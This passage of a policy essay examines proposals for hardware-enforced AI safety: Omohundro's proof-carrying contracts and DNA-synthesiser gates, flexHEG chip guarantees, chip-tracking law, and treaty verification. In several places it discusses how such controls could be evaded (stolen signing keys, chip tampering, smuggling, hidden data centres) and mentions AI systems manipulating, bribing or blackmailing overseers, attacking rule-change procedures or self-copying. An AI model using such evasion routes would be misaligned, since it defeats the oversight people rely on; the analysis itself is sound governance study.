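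In the Future of Life Institute interview, Omohundro compared the first safety rules to the guard rail on a mountain road, which is crude but keeps cars from going over the cliff. He acknowledged that a crude rule can be absurd, since one way to keep technology from killing everybody is to lock people in small cities without electricity. To find better rules he would use digital twins, detailed simulations that companies already build of their factories and update with sensor data. He expects twins of forests, ecosystems and eventually all of human society, in which rule-makers could try out a rule and prove things about it. When the interviewer asked whether the twins would have to include people, Omohundro turned to personal AI assistants that would represent each person's interests. Rule-makers might learn from these assistants what people want, but a proof about pathogens would depend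 on what a stranger will do with a recipe for one.

### Checking actions instead of programs

Omohundro's 2025 essay applies the proof requirement to an AI system's actions rather than to the system itself. The system has to prove that each action it proposes obeys a contract, as in the proof-carrying contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues. The 2023 paper already contained this idea alongside the rule for processors, and Omohundro told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted to limit "actions, not necessarily thoughts".

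This version works much better against leaked models. A gate on a DNA synthesiser checks the order, whoever or whatever sent it, so an order from an altered model on a laptop gets the same check as one from an approved model in a data centre. The developer can also update the model every week without affecting the gate. And there are far fewer DNA synthesisers than computers.

The proposal's weakness is that it can block only dangerous actions that pass through a gate. When a chatbot explains to someone how to grow a pathogen, that person can act on the answer without passing through any gate. A gate on the DNA synthesiser would catch them later, unless the plan needs no synthetic DNA or they have an older machine without a gate. Hacking is a harder case, because the targeted computer would itself have to be the gate. A specification that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials,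 which Tegmark and Omohundro say is quite easy to write, would still admit an attacker with a stolen password.

Omohundro described a first version of the DNA gate that would require less than the 2023 paper's proof that each product is safe for humans. At first, he said, the rules would probably be today's human rules in a form that a machine can check. For a flu project, the proof might include a signature of approval from the head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Engineers could build that now, but the proof would show only that an official had approved the order. The order's safety would depend on the official's judgement.

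This fits badly with his own case against keeping "humans in the loop". He argues that people are too slow to supervise advanced AI, and that an AI system could manipulate, bribe or blackmail them, so he would rather have humans define the rules and machines do the checking. An official whose signature opens the gate would be vulnerable in the same ways. Requiring signatures from several institutions would make such an attack harder, and there is probably no better option until biologists can formally define what makes a sequence harmful.

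Checking each action also takes more work than checking each program, because actions differ and a processor can seldom reuse an earlier result. Most of the extra work is in producing the proofs, which Omohundro says AI systems are only now becoming able to do.

### Keeping a company's program secret

An ordinary proof about a program reveals a lot about how the program works, so a company might refuse to hand one over. Omohundro proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

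A standard illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both hands behind his back, swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right in all of 20 rounds would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

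To apply this to a program, the company publishes the program's hash and proves that it holds a program with that hash that meets the safety specification. The regulator or the chip can verify this claim, but the proof reveals nothing else about the program. Omohundro adds that some of these methods compress a long proof into a very short certificate, and that researchers have already built zero-knowledge versions of theorem provers such as Lean.

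A zero-knowledge proof usually makes cheating extremely unlikely rather than provably impossible, and many of the practical methods also rely on unproved assumptions about cryptography. A larger drawback is that the regulator can't inspect the program for dangers that the specification omits. The method suits a rule that people already trust, such as a list of network addresses, much better than a new rule that they are still learning to write.

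### Power over the rules

A chip that refuses to run forbidden code enforces a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Omohundro raised this problem in 2023, when he called the technology morally neutral and said it could support almost any kind of society, including "a terrible dystopia" if a draconian force took control of the rules. In their joint paper, Tegmark and Omohundro give a similar warning about regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the bodies that regulate them. They write that technical safety work won't be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government and take over the world.

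A bad rule is more dangerous in a provable contract than in an ordinary law. People can disobey a bad law, juries can refuse to convict, and officials can choose not to enforce it in an emergency. A provable contract allows none of this, and a new rule could take effect on millions of chips within hours, so even well-meaning rule-makers could cause great damage. Omohundro said that verified contracts wouldn't have the usual software bugs but could perfectly enforce a rule that nobody really wanted, which he called a huge risk.

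Rules still have to change, and he sees the procedure for changing them as a weak point that an AI system could attack. A single person in charge of the rules for DNA machines would become a target, so he proposes voting. Suppose seven people share the job, any change needs five signatures, and each person has a one-in-ten chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that at least five are corrupt, enough to pass a bad rule, is about one in 5,700, compared with one in ten for a single person. But any three can block a change, and the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 2.6%, which matters when the change would fix a dangerous flaw. If one government appoints all seven, or one AI system can fool them all in the same way, the assumption of independence fails and the vote protects very little.

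Omohundro's other safeguard is a hierarchy of meta-contracts with something like the American Constitution at the top. Nobody could change a contract unless a proof showed that the new version agreed with the contract above it. What "agrees" means is important here. Let $A$ be the set of programs that a new rule allows, $F$ the set that the higher rules forbid, and $G$ the set that they protect. The new rule should satisfy both

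$$A \cap F = \varnothing \qquad\text{and}\qquad G \subseteq A.$$

If the higher rules only forbid things, $G$ is empty, and a government could ban every program in the country without breaking those rules. To protect people from their rulers, the top level has to guarantee that some programs will always run. For example, it might protect any program proven to use no network connection and only a modest amount of computing power.

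A guarantee like that is easy to formalise, and so is a voting procedure, but a right to free speech or a ban on slavery is about as hard to formalise as "Don't harm humans". The hierarchy can therefore protect how rules are made better than it can protect their content. The hierarchy also depends on who writes its top level. Omohundro expects different societies to choose different values, and he described his ideas on this as "pretty much initial thoughts".

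In 2025 he wrote that provable contracts would have to be integrated with the legal system. The most useful way to do this would be to let courts suspend a rule on the chips, as they can suspend a law. The chips would then have to accept orders signed by a court, so anyone who stole the court's signing key could switch off a safety rule everywhere.

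## What existing chips could enforce, and how enforcement could fail

The proof-checking processor that Tegmark and Omohundro described in 2023 is still only a design. But AI chips on sale in 2026 can check digital signatures, report which software they are running, and keep data encrypted while they work on it. Researchers have proposed using these functions to enforce rules, mostly about where chips are and how much computing they do.

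### What AI chips can check now

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip's components. Some chips also have rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an older version with a known flaw.

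Attestation lets someone elsewhere check what firmware and software a machine is running. They send a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and fingerprints of its firmware and software. The random number shows that the report isn't a copy of an old one. Confidential computing adds encryption, so even the machine's owner can't read the data while the chip works on it.

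Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already sells a service based on these functions. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence, generally available since May 2026, uses attestation on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips to confirm that the components are genuine and their configuration is unaltered. An open-source program that customers install on their servers collects data and sends it to Nvidia.

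Secure boot and attestation don't limit what the customer runs. Secure boot checks the manufacturer's firmware but not the AI program, and attestation reports which program is running without stopping it. However, someone who controls something the chip needs can use that report to enforce a rule. For example, a developer could encrypt a model and release the key only to chips whose reports show the approved safeguards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this controlled deployment. It doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer has already released the weights.

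### From a signature to a proof

A valid signature on a program shows only that someone with the signing key approved it, whereas a valid proof shows that the program meets a rule, regardless of who approved it. Web browsers rely on signatures to confirm that a website is genuine. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued such signatures, and signed a false certificate for Google's sites. Browsers accepted the certificate because its signature was valid, until browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar.

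Until chips can check proofs, signatures could support a proof requirement. An authority would run the proof checker on its own computers and sign a program's hash only if the proof passed. The chip would check the signature, as it does for firmware today, and block any customer program without one. Blocking customer programs would be new, but it might need only a firmware update. If the authority also published the proofs, anyone could recheck them and catch the authority approving a program it should have rejected.

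The weak point is the signing key, since anyone who stole it could approve any program and every chip would accept it. Putting the checker on the chip would remove that danger for individual programs. But the rule would still be signed, so anyone who stole the rule-makers' key could replace a strict rule with a weak one. That would be easier to notice than one bad approval, because every chip gets the same rule.

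### Location checks, licences and networking limits

A location check uses the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer takes $t$ milliseconds, the distance $d$ to the chip satisfies

$$d \le 100\,t \text{ km}.$$

A server in Singapore must wait at least about 38 milliseconds for an answer over fibre from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the chip's secret key.

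EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays in this way, along with other server data. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but some Malaysian data centres are within 20 miles of Singapore.

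An expiring operating licence would go further by making a chip stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renewed its authorisation from time to time. Petrie and Aarne think manufacturers could add this to existing chips by changing the firmware. The regulator could make renewal depend on evidence that the owner had followed the rules. If that evidence had to include a safety proof, the licence would enforce the proof requirement without the chip having to check the proof. But outsiders can't add this function, because secure boot accepts only firmware that the chip's makers have signed.

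A third proposal would let each chip exchange data at high speed only within a small fixed group. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so nobody could easily combine a hundred groups to train a frontier model, though a university could still run experiments on one group. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this mechanism a "fixed set" and recommends working on it and on licences now, without waiting for more ambitious hardware. The limit would do little to restrict running a model, which takes far fewer chips than training it.

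### The flexHEG design

The most developed proposal for new hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Dalrymple, the first author of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", came up with the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on it. The design adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip.

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer between the AI chip and everything else. It can inspect the data that goes in and out, encrypt it, and sign statements about it. Suppose a rule caps any training run at $10^{26}$ calculations. Each guarantee processor would count its own chip's calculations, and the processors would combine their counts so that outsiders learned only that the total was below the cap. The processor could also enforce the rule by blocking the chip. To keep the rules current,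 it could require an update about every three months and block the chip if none arrives.

To make these checks harder to evade, Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", which sends the chip's data through the guarantee processor so that nobody has to trust what the chip reports about its own work. They suggest building it into the network interface controller, which connects a chip to other machines. Other companies might be able to do this without the chip maker.

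The secure enclosure surrounds both processors. If someone breaks it open, a detector wipes the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign anything. The detector could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne point out that an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough for checking past use, but enforcing a promise about future use requires one that disables the chip, because otherwise the owner could openly break the promise and keep using the chip.

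Petrie and colleagues discuss rules about training limits, test scores, and required safeguards. A proof checker isn't among their main examples, but the design doesn't rule one out, since the guarantee processor has to run general-purpose programs and a proof checker can be very short.

Petrie and Aarne guess that a 1 or 2% rise in cost would be a significant burden in typical circumstances, and that the limit might be 5% if regulation required the device and 20% if it had high-level support. They don't forecast what the device would cost. Building it into a chip would be most secure, but they estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

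Petrie and colleagues wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. Even on their fastest estimate, if a chip maker started work on new chips in January 2027, they would not displace its older chips at the frontier until the second half of 2030. Adding devices to existing chips would be quicker, but such devices are easier to separate from the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though early ones may have to be less secure and enforce simpler rules.

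### What the law requires

American law is moving towards tracking chips, but not towards checking proofs of safety. The original Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a softer version offered in June for the annual defence bill, would give the department a year to require a mechanism that shows whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. A location check would satisfy this, but so could periodic inspections or a reliable company's confirmation that all its chips are accounted for.

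Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require a kill switch, physical changes to hardware for location checks, or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside an approved area. It does not apply to chips in the United States or to chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The department could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much. It could later require stronger mechanisms. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) calculates from a similar March version that these might not be compulsory until about four years after the act passes.

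The industry has disputed whether chip tracking is possible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him that of course they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, but on 30 November Nvidia announced, without giving a start date, that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence.

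In early December the bill was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairmen had agreed to include it in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress still had to vote on the defence bill.

The Commerce Department acted sooner on remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires an export licence when a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China or another restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. The licence is government permission to ship or transfer chips, not a code that a chip checks. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS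 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule works through paperwork. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns suppliers that if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the law will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. These measures cover where a chip is and who uses it, but not whether the program running on it is safe. The Chip Security Act would also leave out most of the systems a proof requirement is meant for, because American developers train their frontier models largely on chips in the United States.

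### Chips already in use

A lock on new chips does nothing about chips that companies already own. How much this matters depends on how fast the world adds computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that the computing power of all installed Nvidia chips was growing about 2.3-fold a year. Suppose that every new chip carries the lock from some date on, and that all the old chips keep working. If computing power grows by a factor $g$ each year, the unlocked share after $t$ years is

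$$u(t) = g^{-t}.$$

| Growth per year | Time until half of computing power has the lock | Time until 90% has it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 10 months | 2.8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |

If redesigning the chips takes one to four years and a mandate takes effect as soon as the designs are ready, it would cover half of all computing power in roughly two to five years at recent growth rates, including the redesign time, and 90% in four to seven. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, reaching 90% would take about seven to ten years. These figures assume that the mandate covers every maker and every country. If it covered only 60% of new computing power, it could never cover more than 60% of the total.

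Firmware updates and retrofitted devices could extend enforcement to some older chips, but owners could refuse them unless the chips stopped working without them. Fleet Intelligence runs on Nvidia's Hopper generation, including the H100, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia sells millions of data-centre GPUs a year. The November export rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to a restricted company. So for existing chips, checks on owners will probably matter more than locks for several years.

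### Tampering

Researchers have defeated protections in current secure hardware, and an owner with physical possession of a chip has plenty of time to try. The flexHEG reports therefore aim for protection even against governments.

A rule can still work if tampering is possible, as long as inspectors can see the damage. A company that wants to train a frontier model secretly has to tamper with thousands of chips. Suppose it has altered 1% of the chips in a data centre, and inspectors open the cabinets and examine 300 at random. The chance that they miss every altered chip is

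$$0.99^{300} \approx 5\%.$$

Inspections work only if inspectors choose the chips at random and arrive with little warning. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" inspections, which would give owners time to move chips they shouldn't have. Inspections are also much less effective against a group that wants to run one stolen model on a few altered chips. Protection against such a group has to come from keeping the model encrypted and making each chip expensive to open.

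### Smuggling and foreign manufacture

Smugglers already move large numbers of chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a senator's office has counted at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had reached China.

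A location check would show the authorities that a chip had stopped responding, but not where it had gone, because the smuggler could keep it offline. An expiring licence would make smuggling much less profitable, since a chip that can't renew its licence soon becomes useless. The Senate has passed a cheaper measure, which needs no new technology and would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected with their help.

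Foreign manufacture is a harder problem, because a country that makes its own chips can leave the lock out. FDD Action (2026), which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, quotes a former American official who says that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading maker, and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If he is right, buyers would accept some inconvenience to get American chips. But he is comparing single chips, and a country with enough electricity can partly close the gap by linking more of them.

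The Business Times gives the main counterargument, that keeping Nvidia out of China would give Huawei a protected home market where it could improve its chips. A lock that buyers distrust could have the same effect without a ban. It would be safest to keep the restrictions light until an international agreement commits other chip-making countries to the same ones.

### Consumer devices and cheaper training

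Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEGs could govern only frontier AI, which leaves out the small models that people run at home. The usual reply is that small models are less dangerous than large ones, and that controlled deployment can keep the large ones off unlocked machines.

That reply gets weaker as training takes less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ calculations to train today would take about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ in four years. A group of 750 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could do those calculations in about two months. A Chinese company could rent that many chips under the November rule without its supplier needing a licence.

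The authority could lower its thresholds through the regular updates, but each reduction would restrict more ordinary users and have no effect on unlocked chips. A threshold can only provide a delay, because the companies with the most computing power still reach each level of capability first, and everybody else has some time to prepare before the same capability becomes cheap. The lock therefore suits rules for the most capable systems of the day, and would have to be combined with controls on dangerous actions, such as Omohundro's gate on DNA synthesisers.

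### Flaws in the lock and the off switch

A lock built into millions of chips is itself a target for attackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip built to let the American government decrypt messages. Officials insisted it was secure until an AT&T researcher revealed a major design flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

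The comparison applies much better to a chip that outsiders can control than to one that only reports its location. The flexHEG reports respond to it by proposing an open-source design, so that anyone can look for flaws, and a separate small processor that auditors can understand. They acknowledge that a lock built deeply into the main chip is harder to disable but also harder to audit. The lock would suit a formal proof because its program is small and engineers can state exactly what it should do. The proof would not cover faults in the physical chip, which no update can repair.

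Like the short-lived tokens that Tegmark and Omohundro suggested, an expiring licence gives its issuer an off switch. A government could use it to shut down a foreign country's data centres during a dispute, and so could a hacker with the right key. Even an honest authority could cause harm by failing to issue renewals. If each licence lasts 90 days and chips renew on the last day, a week-long failure of the renewal service stops about 8% of all chips. If chips renew every 30 days instead, each always has at least 60 days left, and the same failure stops none.

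Longer licences protect users against accidents, but they give rule-breakers more time to continue. They don't protect anyone against an authority that refuses to renew. Petrie and colleagues suggest that updates could need the approval of several states, and one of their possible rules is a set of workloads that the chip would always allow. Their design separates the mechanism that wipes or destroys a chip from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

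A buyer would still need to trust that the chip contains nothing else. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied there were any. If an ordinary chip raises that suspicion, foreign buyers will probably not accept a chip with a licence system unless they can inspect its design and have a say in licence renewals.

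## Proof requirements in an international agreement

A country that requires proof of safety can enforce the rule on companies within its borders, and perhaps on chips whose makers it controls. To cover the rest of the world, it needs an agreement with other governments, and each of them will want to know whether the others are complying. People use "verification" for both this checking and proof of safety, which causes confusion.

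Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification. In compliance verification, one government checks whether another is keeping a promise, for instance by counting chips or sending inspectors. A treaty that caps the size of training runs needs only compliance verification. Two close allies could agree to require proofs at home and trust each other to comply without inspections. Rivals would need both kinds of verification, because a proof applies only to a program with one particular hash, and someone has to confirm that the machines in the data centre are running that program.

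### Why put proofs in a treaty

If only one country requires proofs, a company can run its unproven system from another. The country could stop anyone from selling an unproven system to its residents, as it does with unapproved drugs, but that wouldn't cover a system that a foreign company or army uses itself. A government can also try to keep its own companies at home. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump said in November he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Such a ban might stop American companies from moving their systems to another country, but it wouldn't apply to Chinese companies.

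Governments face the same dilemma as two companies that each skip safety work because the other might. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A proof requirement that slowed only American labs would shrink that lead, while one that slowed both countries' labs equally would leave it roughly unchanged.

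Proofs are particularly useful between rivals because a government can check a foreign developer's proof with its own program on its own computer, without trusting whoever wrote it. If the developer reports test results instead, the government can't tell how many bad results the developer left out. Omohundro claims that checking proofs this way can yield "trusted results from untrusted AGIs running on untrusted hardware in untrusted countries". For example, if a foreign computer reports that 1,633 is 23 × 71, you can multiply the two numbers yourself. He also lists certificates showing that a program ran correctly or that a model learned from a given set of data. The hardware that checks the results must still be secure, he adds.

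A country can check a result from a foreign computer without trusting that computer, but a treaty mostly governs conduct. For example, multiplying 23 by 71 confirms that they are the factors of 1,633, but it doesn't show what else the computer that found them did that day.

Tegmark and Omohundro want their proof check on powerful hardware to become a global industry standard. Industry standards such as Wi-Fi spread because buyers want devices that work together, but buyers have no such reason to want a chip that refuses to run some programs. A manufacturer that left out the check would therefore gain customers. The governments of all the countries that make advanced chips would probably have to impose the standard together.

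### A sample clause

A treaty could express the requirement in four paragraphs:

An international agreement could forbid each party to operate, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to operate, a covered AI system unless every checker listed in Annex B has accepted a proof that the system meets the specifications in Annex A. Covered systems would be those whose training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, and any modified copies of them. Each party would have to declare every data centre that holds more than 1,000 AI chips and admit inspectors at 48 hours' notice. The parties would review both annexes every six months.

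"Operate" includes a company's internal use, so the clause would cover tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. "Modified copy" covers open-weight models that somebody has retrained.

Annex A, the shared specification, would be the hardest part to negotiate. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by an account linked to Chinese state television, argues that China and the United States must first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They don't yet use the same name for the technology. In September both governments published nearly identical sentences about a new dialogue, but the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, and China wrote "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according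 to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt it.

A formal specification would remove some of this trouble, because both countries could check the same Lean formula instead of relying on English and Chinese wording. But Omohundro reports that a formal text is usually four to ten times as long as the informal version. A ten-page annex would become 40 to 100 pages of logic, which few legislators could read before ratifying it. The parties would do better to start with a property that can be stated in a few lines, such as a list of network addresses that a system may reach.

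Proving even that property requires a world model, here a description of the network around the system, and the other party would want to approve it. A detailed map of a rival's data-centre network would be valuable to a spy agency. A zero-knowledge proof could hide the map, but then the other party couldn't tell whether it was accurate. Inspectors could compare the map with the cables on site and leave without a copy, but they would still remember some of it.

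Annex B would list at least two proof checkers, one written by each party. Each government could trust its own, and anyone trying to cheat would have to find a flaw in both. Flaws are more dangerous under a treaty than under a domestic law. OpenAI reported the flaws it found in Lean, but an intelligence agency might keep one secret and use it. A party might also reject valid proofs to delay its rival. The treaty could require it to name the step it considers invalid, which anyone could then examine.

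Governments will want to exempt military systems, as the EU does in its AI Act. A broad exemption would let a state avoid the requirement by handing a dangerous system to its army, but no major power is likely to sign without some exemption. One compromise would be to require proof of only a few properties for military systems, such as being unable to copy themselves to outside computers, and to let each state use zero-knowledge proofs so that the program stays secret.

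Technology will also change faster than diplomats can ratify amendments. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a vote that binds everyone, without a new ratification. Majority voting can't work between two rivals, since each has a veto, but some changes don't need a vote. If a listed checker accepts a party's proof of a false statement, such as $0 = 1$, the checker is broken, and the treaty could require both parties to stop using it at once.

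### Checking that states comply

Inspectors at a declared data centre need a way to tell what thousands of identical chips have been used for. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit about rules on large training runs, proposes a three-part method.

1. The chip's firmware occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, which an inspector can read later.
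2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at intervals. When inspectors find a fingerprint, the developer must show which declared run it came from.
3. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can collect a large number of them out of the inspectors' sight.

A developer could invent a record, so inspectors repeat parts of the training to see whether they get the same result. Suppose the record divides a run into 1,000 segments and the developer has faked 100 of them. If inspectors repeat 30 segments chosen at random, the chance that they miss every fake is

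$$0.9^{30} \approx 4\%,$$

and the check costs only 3% as much computing as the original run. Shavit wants developers to keep their models and data confidential, so both sides would have to trust the computers on which inspectors repeat the segments.

Computer scientists call this kind of record a "proof of learning", but it is statistical evidence about the past, not a formal proof. It can show that a developer stayed below a limit or left out forbidden data, but not how the finished model will behave. It covers only training, whereas the sample clause also covers use.

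Aarne and Petrie applied the flexHEG chip design to treaties in their 2025 report *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They describe two kinds of agreement. In the first, chips report what they have done. In the second, chips enforce a set of rules that the parties update with joint signatures. Under a proof requirement, a chip in the first kind of agreement could sign a statement giving the hash of the program it ran, and the other state would look up the hash on a list of proven programs. In the second kind, the chip would not run any program that wasn't on the list.

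Reporting chips are easier for governments to accept because a government could still break the agreement, although it would be discovered. Enforcing chips prevent violations, but their owner must share control of its computers with a rival. Aarne and Petrie consider using the devices either at a few high-risk sites or on all AI chips. Their game-theoretic analysis finds that an agreement covering all chips could remain stable, given certain assumptions about what states want and how likely a catastrophe is. Those assumptions may not fit a government that values its lead as much as Bessent does and worries less about catastrophe.

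*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of checking, so that if one fails, others may still catch a violation. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through programmes for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues warn that many of these technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. They have in mind rules such as allowing a state to deploy a powerful model widely only after evaluating its risks and judging them manageable. Inspectors would then check that the evaluation had taken place. If the rule required a proof instead, inspectors could avoid arguing over the quality of the evaluation, but they would still need some of these layers to show which model was running.

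### What scientists and treaty drafters ask for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, came closest to proposing a proof requirement. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell called for red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. They said developers should have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross these lines, and listed rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do so. A developer could therefore meet the standard without a proof.

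In their Venice statement of September 2024, scientists asked governments to require a high-confidence safety case, which need not include a proof, before any model above certain capability thresholds is deployed. They understandably didn't insist on proofs, since nobody could supply one for a frontier model, but inspectors from a rival state would find a safety case much harder to judge than a proof.

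More than 100 researchers from eleven countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, which sets out research priorities but imposes no obligations. The priorities include verifying that AI systems meet their specifications, improving risk assessment, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. The Consensus also argues that competitors share an interest in some safety research. This makes it useful for a proof requirement, because rivals could develop checkers and specifications together without giving each other more capable models.

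Other proposals ask only for limits or bans. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It doesn't specify that developers must supply proofs.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a full draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ calculations and monitor smaller ones down to $10^{22}$. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach $10^{24}$ calculations, so a group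 that stayed below the cluster threshold couldn't break the ban quickly.

Under MIRI's draft, a developer couldn't exceed the limit by proving a system safe. This makes the limit easier to check, because inspectors only have to count chips and calculations, and the parties don't have to agree on what "safe" means. The draft also prohibits some AI research, and inspectors would need separate methods to check that ban. A limit without exceptions also blocks useful systems that someone might be able to prove safe. A later version could let a developer exceed the limit with a proof that both sides' checkers accept, but the parties would first need a specification that they trusted for systems more powerful than any in existence.

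### Two states that suspect a hidden data centre

Suppose two states each think there is a 20% chance that the other has a hidden data centre. Both submit valid proofs for every system they have declared. A cheat would submit those proofs too, so they are no evidence either way. If $H$ means that a hidden site exists and $E$ is the evidence, the probability after seeing the evidence is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}.$$

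For valid proofs, both $P(E \mid H)$ and $P(E \mid \text{not } H)$ are 1, and the answer is still 20%. Now suppose the states search for undeclared sites with methods that would find one 70% of the time, and find nothing. A cheat escapes the search with probability 0.3, so the suspicion falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8} \approx 7\%.$$

The states therefore have only the search for undeclared chips to reassure them. The chip-based layers that Baker and colleagues describe would help little with such chips, so the states would depend mostly on people, chip sales records and intelligence such as satellite images. A training run of $10^{26}$ calculations would take about 8,000 H100s a year at 40% of their top speed. A site with that many chips would draw about 11 megawatts, roughly as much as 9,000 American homes, and could look like a factory from above. A site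 that only runs a stolen model could be far smaller.

An AI treaty would need to let inspectors visit undeclared sites from the start. Until 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. In 1997 the agency approved a protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared places in countries that accept it.

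A proof requirement could make it more tempting to run unproven systems at a hidden site. If proven systems are slower or less capable, a state that cheats gains a bigger lead over states that comply than it would have had without a treaty. The requirement would be safest where meeting it barely reduces capability, as with a gate that controls which network addresses a system can reach.

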